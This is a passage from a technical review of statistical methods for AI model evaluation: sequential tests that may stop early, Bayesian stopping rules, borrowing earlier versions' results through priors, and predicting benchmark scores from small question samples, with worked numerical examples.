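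In the same experiments, an earlier method, Cer-Eval, failed to keep its guaranteed error rate. Cer-Eval sorts questions into groups using the results so far and then computes its interval from the same results. In simulations, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when the test stopped, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

### Does the new model qualify?

Evaluators often need only a yes or no about one model. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) presents PACE, a method for deciding whether a given model ranks among the best *K* in a pool. PACE keeps a betting account against each way the answer could be wrong, and bets on score differences between models on the same question, so the question's difficulty cancels out. On six benchmarks with 15 models each, PACE needed 35% to 54% fewer questions to decide whether a model was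 in the top five than RankCS, an earlier sequential ranking method. When PACE also chose which models to run on each question, it used 46% to 68% fewer model runs than a version of RankCS that drops models once their status is clear.

A model whose score has jumped is easy to place in the top group, even if other models are nearly tied. In one simulation of 12 models, the third and fourth were half a point apart. Finding the whole top three took 182,667 model runs on average, but confirming that the best model was among them took 460. Kuang and Xia proved that any method with a 5% error rate has at least a 90% chance of never stopping when a model is exactly at the cutoff. Evaluators therefore need to set a maximum budget and be willing to report "undecided".

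*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed requirement instead of a rank. In each round, a small language model proposed eight new versions of its own instructions. A version qualified if it gained at least 2 points on mathematics and lost no more than 2 on general knowledge. Scoring all eight and the current version on 3,000 tasks each takes 27,000 trials. The paper's confidence-sequence method, BranchCert, needed 23.2% of those trials on average, or 19.4% when it also used scores from earlier rounds. It made no wrong decisions in 384 replays. Another rule accepted the first version that beat the current one on three mathematics tasks and did no worse on a few general-knowledge tasks. This rule accepted an unqualified version in 58% of replays. The figure rose to 77% with 30 tasks of each kind, probably because ties, which count as rejections, become rarer.

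Task order matters much more in a test that may stop early. If the easy tasks come first, the evaluator sees a misleadingly good record and stops. When Wang and colleagues replaced their random order with a fixed one on public benchmark results, wrong decisions rose from 0.5% to 20.8%.

The guarantee also covers only the scores in the table, so it is a claim about benchmark accuracy. Rerunning the model at temperature zero changed about 6% of the scores. Running fewer trials doesn't always save time. With small batches, BranchCert took about as long as running the full table on the same computer. With a large first batch, it took 29 minutes, compared with 40 and 54 minutes for two full runs.

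### Posterior probabilities and repeated looks

Many Bayesians consider these corrections unnecessary because the posterior depends on the prior and the results, but not on why the evaluator stopped. Six successes in 20 trials give the same posterior whether the evaluator planned to run 20 trials or to stop at the sixth success.

The false-clearance rate depends on the stopping rule. Suppose an evaluator starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior, checks after every task, and clears the model as soon as the posterior probability that its success rate is below 20% reaches 95%, stopping after 100 tasks if that never happens. A model that succeeds exactly 20% of the time will pass this test about 18% of the time, compared with 4.7% if the evaluator checks only once, after all 100 tasks.

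The 95% and the 18% are consistent because they measure different things. If models' true success rates follow the prior exactly, at most 5% of the models that pass are dangerous, however often the evaluator looks at the results. The 18% applies to one particular model at the threshold. For a missile with a new payload and a long record, a Bayesian can fairly argue that such cases are too rare to justify extra trials. Nobody knows how often dangerous jumps occur in frontier models, so a safety claim about one should rest on an error rate that holds for every possible success rate. The evaluator can still use a posterior, but has to raise the 95% requirement until simulations show an acceptable rate of false clearance.

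The two approaches also overlap, because the evenly split bet against a 50% success rate is a Bayes factor. It divides the average probability of the results under the Beta(1, 1) prior by their probability at exactly 50%. By Ville's inequality, if the true rate is 50%, this Bayes factor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A Bayesian who stops when it reaches 20 therefore also meets the classical requirement.

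### What another trial is worth

An evaluator can also stop when another trial would cost more than it is worth. *Adaptive Test & Evaluation via Bayesian Decision Theory* (Ferry, Crookston and Ahmed, 2024) gives the example of a weapon that costs $400 million to build and is worth $1 billion if it works. If it has a 50% chance of working, building it has an expected value of $100 million. A $20 million test that shows beforehand whether the weapon works raises the expected value to $280 million, because the Pentagon can then avoid building one that doesn't.

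Real trials provide only partial information, so the calculation has to include what the evaluator would do after each possible result. Ferry and colleagues solved it exactly for a system that can only hit or miss. Testing is most valuable when the evidence is close to the boundary between two decisions. If trials take fewer resources, it makes sense to continue even when the evidence is further from that boundary.

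An evaluator who looks only one trial ahead can stop a test too early. Suppose a model either succeeds on 5% of hacking tasks or has jumped to 50%, and the evaluator puts the chance of a jump at 20%. Releasing a model that has jumped would do $100 million of harm, and holding back a harmless one would cost $10 million. Without any trials, the evaluator should hold the model back, at an expected cost of $8 million. A single trial is worth nothing because neither result would change that decision. Even if the model fails the task, the chance of a jump is still 11.6%, and releasing makes sense only below 9.1%. Two failed tasks lower the chance to 6.5%. Running two trials and releasing the model only if it fails both cuts the expected cost to $5.8 million, so the two trials together are worth $2.2 million. A full calculation has to cover every possible sequence of future trials, which soon becomes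 intractable for realistic systems.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. If the evaluator in this example had put the chance of a jump at 0.1%, the best choice without trials would have been to release the model, and the same two trials would have been worth about $25. An evaluator who trusts that prior will release the model without running any trials, so no test result can correct the prior.

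This objection applies more to the claim that a model is safe than to the decision to stop. A confidence sequence is valid under any stopping rule, including one based on costs, so the evaluator can use a rough estimate of value to decide when to stop and base the safety claim on the confidence sequence. If the prior was wrong, the test may end too soon to clear the model, but the risk of wrongly clearing it stays below 5%. Weapons testers can't do this as easily because they often schedule and pay for all the trials in advance. Ferry and colleagues add that stakeholders find it hard to express their priorities in dollars, and putting a dollar value on the harm an AI model might do seems at least as hard.

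### Scores from tests that stop early

Even a test with the right error rate can give a misleading score, because a test that stops on a striking result tends to stop when luck has exaggerated that result. Suppose an evaluator runs trials until the first success, then reports successes divided by trials. For a model with a true success rate of 10%, the average reported score is 25.6%, because some tests stop after one or two trials and report 100% or 50%. Stopping early to clear a model tends to understate its success rate. Any model that passes the 14-task test has a score of zero, even if its true rate is 15%.

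Pooling many tests reduces the problem because longer tests count for more. In the first example, total successes divided by total trials is close to 10%. An evaluator with only one test can't pool. *Sequential Analysis* recommends reporting an adjusted estimate where software can calculate one, along with the raw score for anyone who later combines studies. Adjustments exist only for common designs. Methods that choose their own questions have the same weakness. The estimate that *CELEUS* reports is unbiased at any trial number fixed beforehand, but not necessarily when it stops.

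If the score will be used in a forecast for the next model, the evaluator should run a fixed number of new tasks after the decision and report the result from those alone. Otherwise the record of earlier versions will contain exaggerated highs and lows, and some of the apparent jumps between versions will come from the stopping rule.

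## Building earlier versions' results into a prior

An evaluator can also run fewer trials by counting results from earlier versions. Suppose an old model solved 30 of 100 tasks, and its successor has solved 18 of 20 new tasks of the same kind. If the evaluator starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and pools all 120 trials, the new model's estimated success rate is 40%. Without the old results, it is 86%. Given the old model's record, the chance of 18 or more successes was below one in a million. Statisticians call such a mismatch prior-data conflict.

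Drug regulators face the same problem when a company tests an adult medicine in children. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), warns that the adult results alone would often meet the usual standard for success, so if they counted in full, the children's results might make no difference. The analyst therefore has to discount the old data. The discount can be static, meaning it stays the same whatever the new results are, or dynamic, meaning it grows as the new results move away from the old.

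### Fixed discounts

The simplest static discount is the power prior, which Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review along with several dynamic methods. The analyst takes the likelihood of the old results, which is their probability as a function of the success rate *p*, and raises it to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

prior(p) ∝ [p³⁰(1−p)⁷⁰]ᵃ × initial prior

If the initial prior is Beta(1, 1), the power prior is Beta(1+30*a*, 1+70*a*). Setting *a* to 0 discards the old model's results, and setting it to 1 gives them the same weight as new results. The Army's widened missile prior, Beta(16, 2.03), is a power prior with *a* of about 0.13.

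A prior's effective sample size is the number of new trials it counts for. For a power prior, this is roughly the number of old trials multiplied by the power *a*, so a power of 0.2 makes the 100 old trials count as 20. The estimate is then 60% if the new model solves 18 of 20 tasks and 40% if it solves ten. The 60% estimate is still far too low, because a static discount stays the same even when the new results conflict with the old ones.

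The normalized power prior makes the discount dynamic by treating *a* as unknown and giving it its own prior. Chen and colleagues warn that the analyst must include the constant that makes the power prior's total probability 1 for each value of *a*. Without that constant, a prior on *a* that looks neutral may favor some values over others.

Suppose every power from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, so the average is 0.5. After 18 successes in 20 trials, the average power falls to about 0.02 and the estimated success rate is 82%. After 10 successes in 20, the average power falls only to about 0.45, and the estimate is 38%. Twenty trials are enough to reveal a huge jump, but they provide little information about how much to discount earlier results when the jump is smaller.

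### Letting versions differ

Another approach is to assume that the two models have different success rates and state how far apart they are likely to be. The commensurate prior does this with a bell curve around the old model's rate. If θ is the log-odds of success, then

θ_new ~ Normal(θ_old, 1/τ)

where a large τ means that the versions are probably close. The analyst usually gives τ a prior too. In the software that Chen and colleagues use, one part of that prior sits near τ = 200 and the other covers values from about 0 to 3. If the old model's true rate is 30%, τ = 200 puts the new one between 27% and 33% with 95% probability, and τ = 1 puts it between 6% and 75%. Chen and colleagues advise analysts to check these defaults for each problem.

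With several earlier versions, the analyst can estimate the spread between them. A hierarchical model assumes that each version's log-odds comes from a common distribution:

θᵥ ~ Normal(μ, σ²) for every version *v*

If σ is zero, all versions have the same success rate and the model pools their results completely. As σ grows, each version's estimate depends more on its own trials. Medical statisticians call the resulting prediction for a new study the meta-analytic predictive prior.

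This model treats versions as exchangeable, which successive AI models are not. For a similar problem with groups of patients, the FDA suggests modeling the known differences first and treating only what remains as exchangeable. An evaluator can do the same for AI models by forecasting each version's log-odds from earlier ones and letting σ describe the departures from the forecast. With a single old version and a forecast of no change, this reduces to the commensurate prior with σ = 1/√τ.

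The effective sample size is then about

1 / [p(1−p)(s² + σ²)]

where *s*² is the variance of the old log-odds estimate, here 0.048. More old trials reduce *s*² but have no effect on σ. The table uses five values of σ that *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) describes as ranging from small to very large for differences between medical studies.

| σ | Description | 95% range for the new model if the old one's true rate is 30% | Value of 100 old trials | Value of unlimited old trials |
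|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | Small | 25% to 35% | 75 new trials | 305 |
| 0.25 | Moderate | 21% to 41% | 43 | 76 |
| 0.5 | Substantial | 14% to 53% | 16 | 19 |
| 1 | Large | 6% to 75% | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 | Very large | 1% to 96% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If versions differ by as much as σ = 1, the old model's record, however long, is worth fewer than five trials of the new one. An evaluator who can run five more trials gains more by running them, because they require no assumption about how similar the versions are.

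### Estimating the spread from two or three versions

The prior now depends heavily on σ, which is hard to estimate from a short record. Suppose the evaluator knows exactly how far each earlier version departed from its forecast and estimates σ from the scatter of these departures. The 95% confidence interval for σ runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate with two departures, from 0.5 to 6 times with three, and from 0.8 to 1.4 times with 27. In practice, sampling error in each departure makes a short record even less informative.

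A Bayesian analysis still produces an answer, but it comes mostly from the prior on σ. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) gives a two-study example in which the posterior for σ was very similar to the prior. A common choice is the half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve centered on zero. Its scale sets how large σ is likely to be. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) recommends a scale of 0.5 for many medical applications and 1 if very large differences seem possible.

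The choice matters most for jumps. Suppose two earlier versions differed from their forecasts by +0.2 and −0.3 in log-odds, and the forecast for the new model is 30%. The four analyses below use the same data.

| Scale of the prior on σ | Chance that the new model's rate is at least 50% | Chance that it is at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1 in 1,600 | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 14,000 |
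| 1 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 150 |

An evaluator can get more information about σ by including departures observed on other benchmarks and in other developers' models, such as those of the 27 models in the BenchPress forecasting test. This assumes the new model's departure will resemble theirs, which is a weaker assumption than full exchangeability of scores, but a new training method could still make it false.

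### Mixing old data with a vague prior

The robust mixture prior allows for the possibility that the old results are irrelevant. The analyst gives part of the prior probability to a distribution based on the old data and the rest to a vague one:

prior(p) = w × Beta(31, 71) + (1−w) × Beta(1, 1)

Here *w* is the probability, before the test, that the old data apply. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets a weight of 0.2 on the vague part as a 20% chance of prior-data conflict. According to Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, the weight on the old data after the test is

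w′ = w m_old / [w m_old + (1−w) m_vague]

where each *m* is the probability of the new results under that part of the prior. With *w* = 0.8, the results for 20 new trials are:

| Tasks solved | Full pooling | Mixture | No borrowing | Final weight on old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 30% | 32% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 37% | 50% | 77% |
| 12 | 35% | 50% | 59% | 38% |
| 14 | 37% | 66% | 68% | 6% |
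| 18 | 40% | 86% | 86% | 0.004% |

Eighteen successes have a probability of about 1 in 2 million under the old data and 1 in 21 under the vague prior, so the old data's weight falls to about 0.00004. Ten successes have a probability of 4.0% under the old data and 4.8% under the vague prior. These probabilities are close, so the weight hardly changes, and the estimate is 13 points lower than it would be without borrowing.

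More trials correct this slowly. If the new model keeps solving half its tasks, the mixture's estimate is 41% after 40 trials and 46% after 80. Starting with equal weights helps more, raising the estimate after the first 20 trials to 43%.

The next table gives the root mean square error of each estimate, in percentage points, over many repetitions of the 20-trial test. This measure of typical error combines bias and chance variation.

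| New model's true rate | Full pooling | Mixture | No borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 16.5 | 13.7 | 10.2 |
| 60% | 24.8 | 15.9 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 33.2 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 49.8 | 7.3 | 7.1 |

The mixture does much better than no borrowing if nothing has changed, and almost as well as no borrowing after a huge jump. It does worst after a moderate jump. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls* (2025) describes the same pattern in simulated trials that added earlier patients to the control group. As the new control group's response rate rose above the earlier patients' rate, the harm from dynamic borrowing first grew and then shrank.

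No method removes this weakness. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) concludes that dynamic methods work well for some sizes of conflict and poorly for others, so the analyst has to choose one using outside knowledge of how large the conflict is likely to be. The evaluator of a new frontier model does not have that knowledge.

In a test for dangerous abilities, the error also usually points the wrong way, because the old model tends to be the weaker one. Suppose the danger threshold is 40% and the new model solves ten of 20 tasks. The mixture gives a 75% probability that the model is below the threshold, compared with 17% without borrowing. (A later section covers how often tests that borrow clear a dangerous model.)

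### How vague the vague part should be

Making the vague part of the mixture very wide gives the old data more weight, so it doesn't protect the estimate when the old and new results conflict. Suppose the new model solves 14 of 20 tasks. With Beta(1, 1) as the vague part, the old data end up with 6% of the weight and the estimate is 66%. With a normal distribution for the log-odds with a standard deviation of 100, the old data end up with 75% of the weight and the estimate falls to 45%. A standard deviation of 1,000 raises the weight to 97%.

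Such a wide curve puts nearly all its probability on success rates indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, so it makes 14 successes in 20 very improbable. The old data then look good by comparison. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Beta(1, 1) avoids the problem and is a standard choice for yes-or-no results. For measurements that follow a bell curve, Weru and colleagues discuss the option of a vague part that carries as much information as a single observation. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that a very wide part can also work if the analyst chooses its width and weight together.

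A mixture can also produce a posterior with two peaks. After 12 successes in 20 trials, one peak is near 35% and the other is near 60%. The average is 50%, which is less plausible than either peak. Weru and colleagues treat strongly separated peaks as a sign that the conflict is unresolved. In that case, the evaluator should report both peaks and run more trials if possible.

Effective sample size is harder to define for a mixture. For the prior above, the weighted average of the two parts' sample sizes is 82 trials, but a single Beta distribution with the same mean and variance is equivalent to only about eight. The FDA notes that several definitions exist and recommends reporting the effective sample size over the whole plausible range of outcomes. Using the weighted average, the prior is equivalent to 79 trials after ten successes in 20, but to only two after 18 successes in 20.

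### Old trials in model rankings

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, tested whether results from older models help rank their updated versions. They simulated eight models with different chances of success on 30 questions, then created 50,000 random sets of updates. The updates shifted a model's expected success rate by at most seven percentage points, but they changed the ranking of the eight models in about 86% of cases.

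The researchers added between one and 16 old trials per question to the new ones, giving each old trial the same weight as a new one. When there were few new trials, the old results made the ranking more accurate. But as new trials accumulated, adding 16 old trials per question made the ranking less accurate than using the new trials alone. With 16 old trials and 16 new ones, the new results determine less than half of each estimate.

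The simulation drew new chances of success for every question at each update, so a question that was easy for the old model was no more likely than any other to be easy for the new one. Real updates probably preserve some of the old model's pattern of easy and hard questions, which would make the old results more useful than in the simulation. But the simulation also left out large jumps, and Hariri and colleagues have yet to work out how many old trials to use in real cases. They suggest borrowing old results not only for newer versions but also for fine-tuned models (which get additional training) and quantized ones (which store the same parameters less precisely to save memory).

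### Partial pooling with few trials

Agent tests can be so expensive that evaluators have very few results to work with. In *HiBayES*, a summary of its statistical framework, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that solving a single task often takes hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. The framework fits hierarchical models to evaluation results. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, recommend it particularly when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points.

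The method uses partial pooling, which shares information between groups of results without treating them as identical. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. An average of all the answers would have mostly reflected reasoning because it had more questions. The hierarchical model put overall performance halfway between the two areas, with a wider interval than the ordinary standard error implied. Another example used GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, with only ten attempts per task. The method could handle tasks that a model always solved or always failed.

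These examples pool results across areas of skill. The same structure works for versions of a model, but the priors may not. For the spread between coding and reasoning, Luettgau and colleagues used a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. If the spread between versions, σ, is 0.1 and a new version has 20 trials with a success rate near 50%, its own results get only about 5% of the weight, and the rest goes to the average of the other versions. If σ is 1, its own results get 83%. The narrow prior mattered much less in Luettgau and colleagues' study because they had thousands of answers in each area.

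Luettgau and colleagues also suggest basing priors on experience with models from the same family or developer, and checking what results those priors predict before running the test. For a new version, that check should include a large jump in score. A prior that makes a rise from 30% to 90% practically impossible is too narrow for a frontier model.

### Pooling phases of weapons tests

Weapons testers combine data across phases of testing as well as across versions. *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, by Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, combines developmental and operational tests of the Stryker, an armored vehicle with several variants on a common chassis. The Stryker was required to average at least 1,000 miles between serious failures. In the operational test, the six vehicles of the commander's variant had one failure in total, which gave an estimate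 of 8,494 miles between failures, although none of the six had traveled more than 2,000 miles. The developmental test had given an estimate below 2,200 miles.

The hierarchical model gave each variant its own failure rate but assumed that reliability dropped by the same factor for all of them between developmental and operational testing. This produced a more believable figure for the commander's variant, narrower intervals for variants with few failures, and an estimate for the medical evacuation variant, which had no operational failures. Fronczyk and colleagues could defend the pooling because the vehicles had no major changes between the two phases.

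The common factor could only lower reliability, so the model ruled out an improvement whatever the data. In a second, invented example, engineers fixed faults between three test phases, and the model required reliability to improve from each phase to the next. This model showed clear improvement in all four vehicles, while separate analyses of each phase showed it in only two. Fronczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption made the results more definitive. If an evaluator builds steady progress into a model of AI versions, the results will likewise show steady progress, whether or not it occurred.

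Changes to a system between test phases call for different priors. *A Framework for Using Priors in a Continuum of Testing* (Sieck, Krometis and Thorsen, 2024) considers how priors should change when developers significantly modify a system during testing. In this framework, testers can start with priors that carry almost no information and move to more informative ones as relevant results accumulate.

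### Minor updates and new training runs

How much to discount earlier versions' results depends on what the developer changed. On ARC-AGI-3, a prior centered on no change with σ = 0.5 log-odds units would have been reasonable for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 0.3 units above its predecessor. The same prior would have been badly wrong for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 3.0 units above its predecessor, six standard deviations from the prior's center.

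Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed, since developers choose them as they like. Even a small technical change can have a large effect, as when two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Before borrowing from old results, the evaluator should ask the developer whether the new model comes from a new training run, further training of the old model, or only a change in how the old model runs. The evaluator should also check that the old trials used comparable tasks, scaffolds, token budgets and scoring. The FDA similarly asks whether old and new studies measured the same thing in the same way, and suggests reanalyzing the old data by the new method where possible.

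No study has established standard discounts for these cases, but the effective sample sizes above suggest a starting point:

| Change | Starting point | Value of 100 old trials |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters, such as a quantized copy | σ = 0.25, plus a vague part with 20% weight | At most 43 new trials |
| Further training of the old model | σ = 0.5 to 1, plus a vague part with 50% weight | At most 5 to 16 |
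| New training run, or unknown changes | Beta(1, 1) prior | None |

These values are judgments, and the evaluator should fix them before seeing any results. The evaluator should also repeat the analysis without the old data, as Sieck and Kolsti advise. If the decision changes, it depends on the borrowed results, and the new model needs more trials.

Old results are more useful when the evaluator wants to know how much better the new model is than the old one. That comparison also needs an estimate for the old model, which its earlier trials can provide if neither the model nor the test setup has changed. An evaluator who has 100 usable trials of the old model can use most of the new trials to test the new one. A few fresh trials of the old model will reveal a large change in the setup, but not a small one.

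## Reusing earlier models' answers to the same questions

If many earlier models have answered the same questions, their results on each question show which questions are hard and which require similar skills. An evaluator who knows this may need only a small sample of questions to estimate a new model's score on a large benchmark. This assumes less than borrowing an earlier model's score, because the same questions can still be harder than the rest for a new model that is far better than its predecessors.

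### Fifty questions instead of thousands

In benchmark prediction, evaluators run a new model on some of a benchmark's questions and estimate its score on all of them. The simplest method averages the model's scores on a random sample of questions, without using the old models' answers. Other methods use the old answers to choose the questions, to convert the results into an estimate, or both. For example, an evaluator can fit a regression that predicts the old models' full scores from their answers to the sampled questions, then apply it to the new model's answers.

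*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. Five of the methods were already in use and six were new to this problem. Each method had the complete answers of some models and had to estimate the scores of others from 50 questions. In the first test, the models with complete answers were a random sample. In the second, they were the lowest-scoring half, and the methods had to estimate the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the 11 methods.

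| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response model with clustered questions | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Among similar models, choosing questions carefully added little. Regression on one random sample reduced the error by 37% on average, and searching through 10,000 samples reduced it by 42%. For stronger models, the same two regressions had almost three times the error of the plain average, and no existing method consistently beat the plain average. Even with 200 questions, regression on a random sample still had an error of 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0.

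As a simplified example, suppose the old models averaged 40% and the regression moves every sample score halfway toward that average. If a new model's true score is 45%, this halves the random error and lowers the estimate by only about 2.5 points. If its true score is 90%, the estimate will be about 65%, no matter how many questions the evaluator uses. In a test for dangerous abilities, that underestimate makes the evaluator more likely to clear a dangerous model.

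Better regressions also do poorly on models unlike the ones they were fitted to. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, developed a method that picks informative questions with little overlap. With a tenth of the questions and 30 old models, its average error on similar models was 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for a random sample. When they fitted it to models from the bottom half and tested it on the top 30%, its error rose to 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for a random sample. They advise against using the method's question subsets on models much stronger or weaker than the old ones, because such models may pass or fail every question in the subset.

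These tests are harsh, because every new model is better than every old one. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also split models by date in *Random Is Almost Enough?*. The plain average of a random sample had an error of 2.0 points on the newer models. The two best methods that learn from old records had errors of 2.2 and 2.3, and the others did much worse. So relying on old records can add only a little error, but it still gave no benefit. The main experiments gave each method only five old models, which puts methods that need a long record at a disadvantage.

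Ling and colleagues got a modest improvement by using old models only to choose the sample. Their method, BestRand, draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one where five old models' scores are closest to their scores on a larger pool. The new model's estimated score is then its plain average on that subset. BestRand's error on newer models was 1.7 points.

### Correcting the predictions

AIPW beat the plain average in both of Zhang and colleagues' tests. It uses the old models' answers to predict the new model's result on every question, then corrects the predictions using a random sample of real results:

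estimate = average prediction for the whole benchmark + (average result on the sample − average prediction for the sample)

The part in parentheses is the correction term. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. From earlier models' answers, the evaluator predicts that the new model has a 90% chance of success on each of 600 easy questions and a 10% chance on each of 400 hard ones, so the average prediction is 58%. The evaluator then draws 100 questions at random and happens to get 70 easy ones and 30 hard ones, for which the average prediction is 66%.

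If the new model resembles the old ones, it might get 63 of the easy questions and 3 of the hard ones right, for a score of 66%. The estimate is then 58 + (66 − 66) = 58%, which is the model's true score. The plain average is 8 points too high because the sample happened to contain too many easy questions, and the correction term removes that error.

Now suppose the model has improved sharply and can answer every easy question and 80% of the hard ones. Its true score is 92%. On the sample it gets 70 + 24 = 94 right, so the estimate is 58 + (94 − 66) = 86%. This is much closer to the true score than the original prediction of 58%, but the plain average of 94% is closer still. The predicted gap between easy and hard questions was too large for this model, so the estimate overcorrected for the sample's extra easy questions.

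Over many random samples, the estimate is still right on average. A sample's average prediction may be above or below the average prediction for the whole benchmark, but these differences cancel in the long run. Bad predictions therefore make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. The table gives the standard errors in this example, in percentage points. The last column uses the new model's own success rates on easy and hard questions in place of the old predictions.

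| New model | True score | Plain average | Old predictions, corrected | Refitted predictions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the old ones | 58% | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Has jumped | 92% | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Zhang and colleagues' version of AIPW refits the predictions for each new model, which probably explains why it seldom did worse than the plain average. An evaluator has to estimate the new success rates from the same small sample, which makes the real benefit smaller than in the last column and the estimate only approximately unbiased. With 50 questions, AIPW reduced the error by 30% for similar models and by 13% for stronger ones. For the stronger models, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 200 questions, the reduction for stronger models was only 2%.

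Running more questions is often simpler than reusing earlier models' answers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a random sample with twice as many questions beats every other method, even among similar models. Their averages support this for stronger models, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random questions and 4.0 with AIPW on 50. For similar models, however, the best regression had a smaller error with 50 questions (2.7 points) than the plain average had with 100 (3.3).

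### Factorized Active Querying

An evaluator can use the same correction while choosing questions that are likely to be informative. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, call their method Factorized Active Querying, or FAQ. It works on a bank, meaning a fixed set of questions that old models have already attempted:

1. Fit a factor model to the old answers. It describes each old model by a list of abilities *u* and each question by a list of matching demands *v*. The chance of a right answer is σ(*u*·*v*), where *u*·*v* multiplies each ability by its demand and adds up the results. This is an item response model with several abilities instead of one.
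2. Start with the assumption that the new model has the old models' average abilities, with as much uncertainty as the spread among them.
3. Give every question a probability of selection and draw one. Early in the test, favor questions that would reveal most about the new model's abilities. Later, favor questions whose outcome is hardest to predict.
4. Run the question, use the result to calculate an estimate of the score, and update the new model's abilities.
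5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a planned number of questions, then average the estimates.

The estimate from a single question is

φ = average prediction for the bank + (*x* − *p*) / (*Nq*)

where *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *p* is the predicted chance of success on that question, *N* is the number of questions in the bank and *q* is the question's probability of selection. Dividing by *q* compensates for choosing some questions more often than others.

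A bank of two questions is enough to check this. Suppose the factor model predicts a 90% chance of success on the first question and 10% on the second, for an average of 50%. The evaluator selects the first with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. The new model can answer both, so its true score is 100%.

- If the evaluator draws the first question, φ = 0.5 + 0.1/(2 × 0.25) = 0.7.
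- If the evaluator draws the second, φ = 0.5 + 0.9/(2 × 0.75) = 1.1.

The average is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 1.1 = 1.0, which is correct even though both predictions were too low. Any other predictions would give the same average, and so would any other selection probabilities, provided that neither probability is zero and the evaluator sets them before seeing the result.

A very small *q* causes a different problem. FAQ spreads a small part of the selection probability, often 5%, evenly over the bank so that every question can be drawn. A question that old models nearly always failed may have little more than this minimum probability. If the evaluator draws it and the new model gets it right, φ rises by about 1/0.05, or 20. In a test of 500 questions, that one answer adds 4 percentage points to the estimated score. Such draws are rare, but after a jump they make the interval wider.

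### How much FAQ saves

Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on the answers of about 4,400 open models to 21,600 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They fitted it to the 2,200 models released first and estimated the scores of the rest. With a complete record of old answers, FAQ needed a fifth to a quarter as many questions as uniform random sampling to produce an interval of the same width. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions chosen by FAQ gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 random ones did. The best alternative they tried needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions as FAQ.

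The fivefold figure may overstate FAQ's advantage. Wu and colleagues' formula for uniform sampling includes each question independently and divides the number of right answers by the planned sample size, not the actual one. For a model that answers 40% of questions correctly, this estimate has about 1.7 times the variance of a plain average over a fixed number of questions. If they used this formula in the comparison, a fivefold gain over it would be about a threefold gain over the plain average.

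The gain also depends on how well old answers predict new ones. The next table shows how many random questions each chosen question was worth on a bank of 9,574 questions.

| Test | Questions saved: value of one chosen question |
|---|---|
| Quarter of new models that the old answers predicted best | 5.4 random questions |
| Quarter that they predicted worst | 2.6 |
| All new models, without the newer half of the old ones | 3.3 to 3.6 |
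| Models based on Qwen2.5, without any of that family in the record | 2.5 to 3.6 |

In all these cases, the 95% intervals covered the true score between 94% and 96% of the time. This is good evidence that wrong predictions reduce the savings but not the coverage. But even the worst-predicted quarter of models were open models much like those in the record, and a frontier model from a new kind of training run could be harder to predict.

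FAQ also needs a record of earlier models' answers, which few outside evaluators have. It still worked well with 12% of those answers available, but with 0.1% its advantage over the best alternative was small. Tuning it takes extra trials on other models. Wu and colleagues designed it for organizations that repeatedly test many variants, such as fine-tuned and quantized models, and can spread this effort over all of them.

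### The limits of the interval

FAQ's estimate is unbiased at any sample size, but the coverage of its interval only approaches 95% as the number of questions grows. The interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, so it is a poor choice for a small test or for showing that a failure is rare. Wu and colleagues also calculated an interval from a standard inequality that holds at every sample size, but with 1,200 questions its half-width was 157 percentage points, more than the full 0–100% scale.

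The guarantee also requires the evaluator to follow the selection rule exactly. FAQ can draw the same question twice. When Wu and colleagues excluded questions already drawn but kept the same formulas, coverage fell well short of 95% in moderate and large samples.

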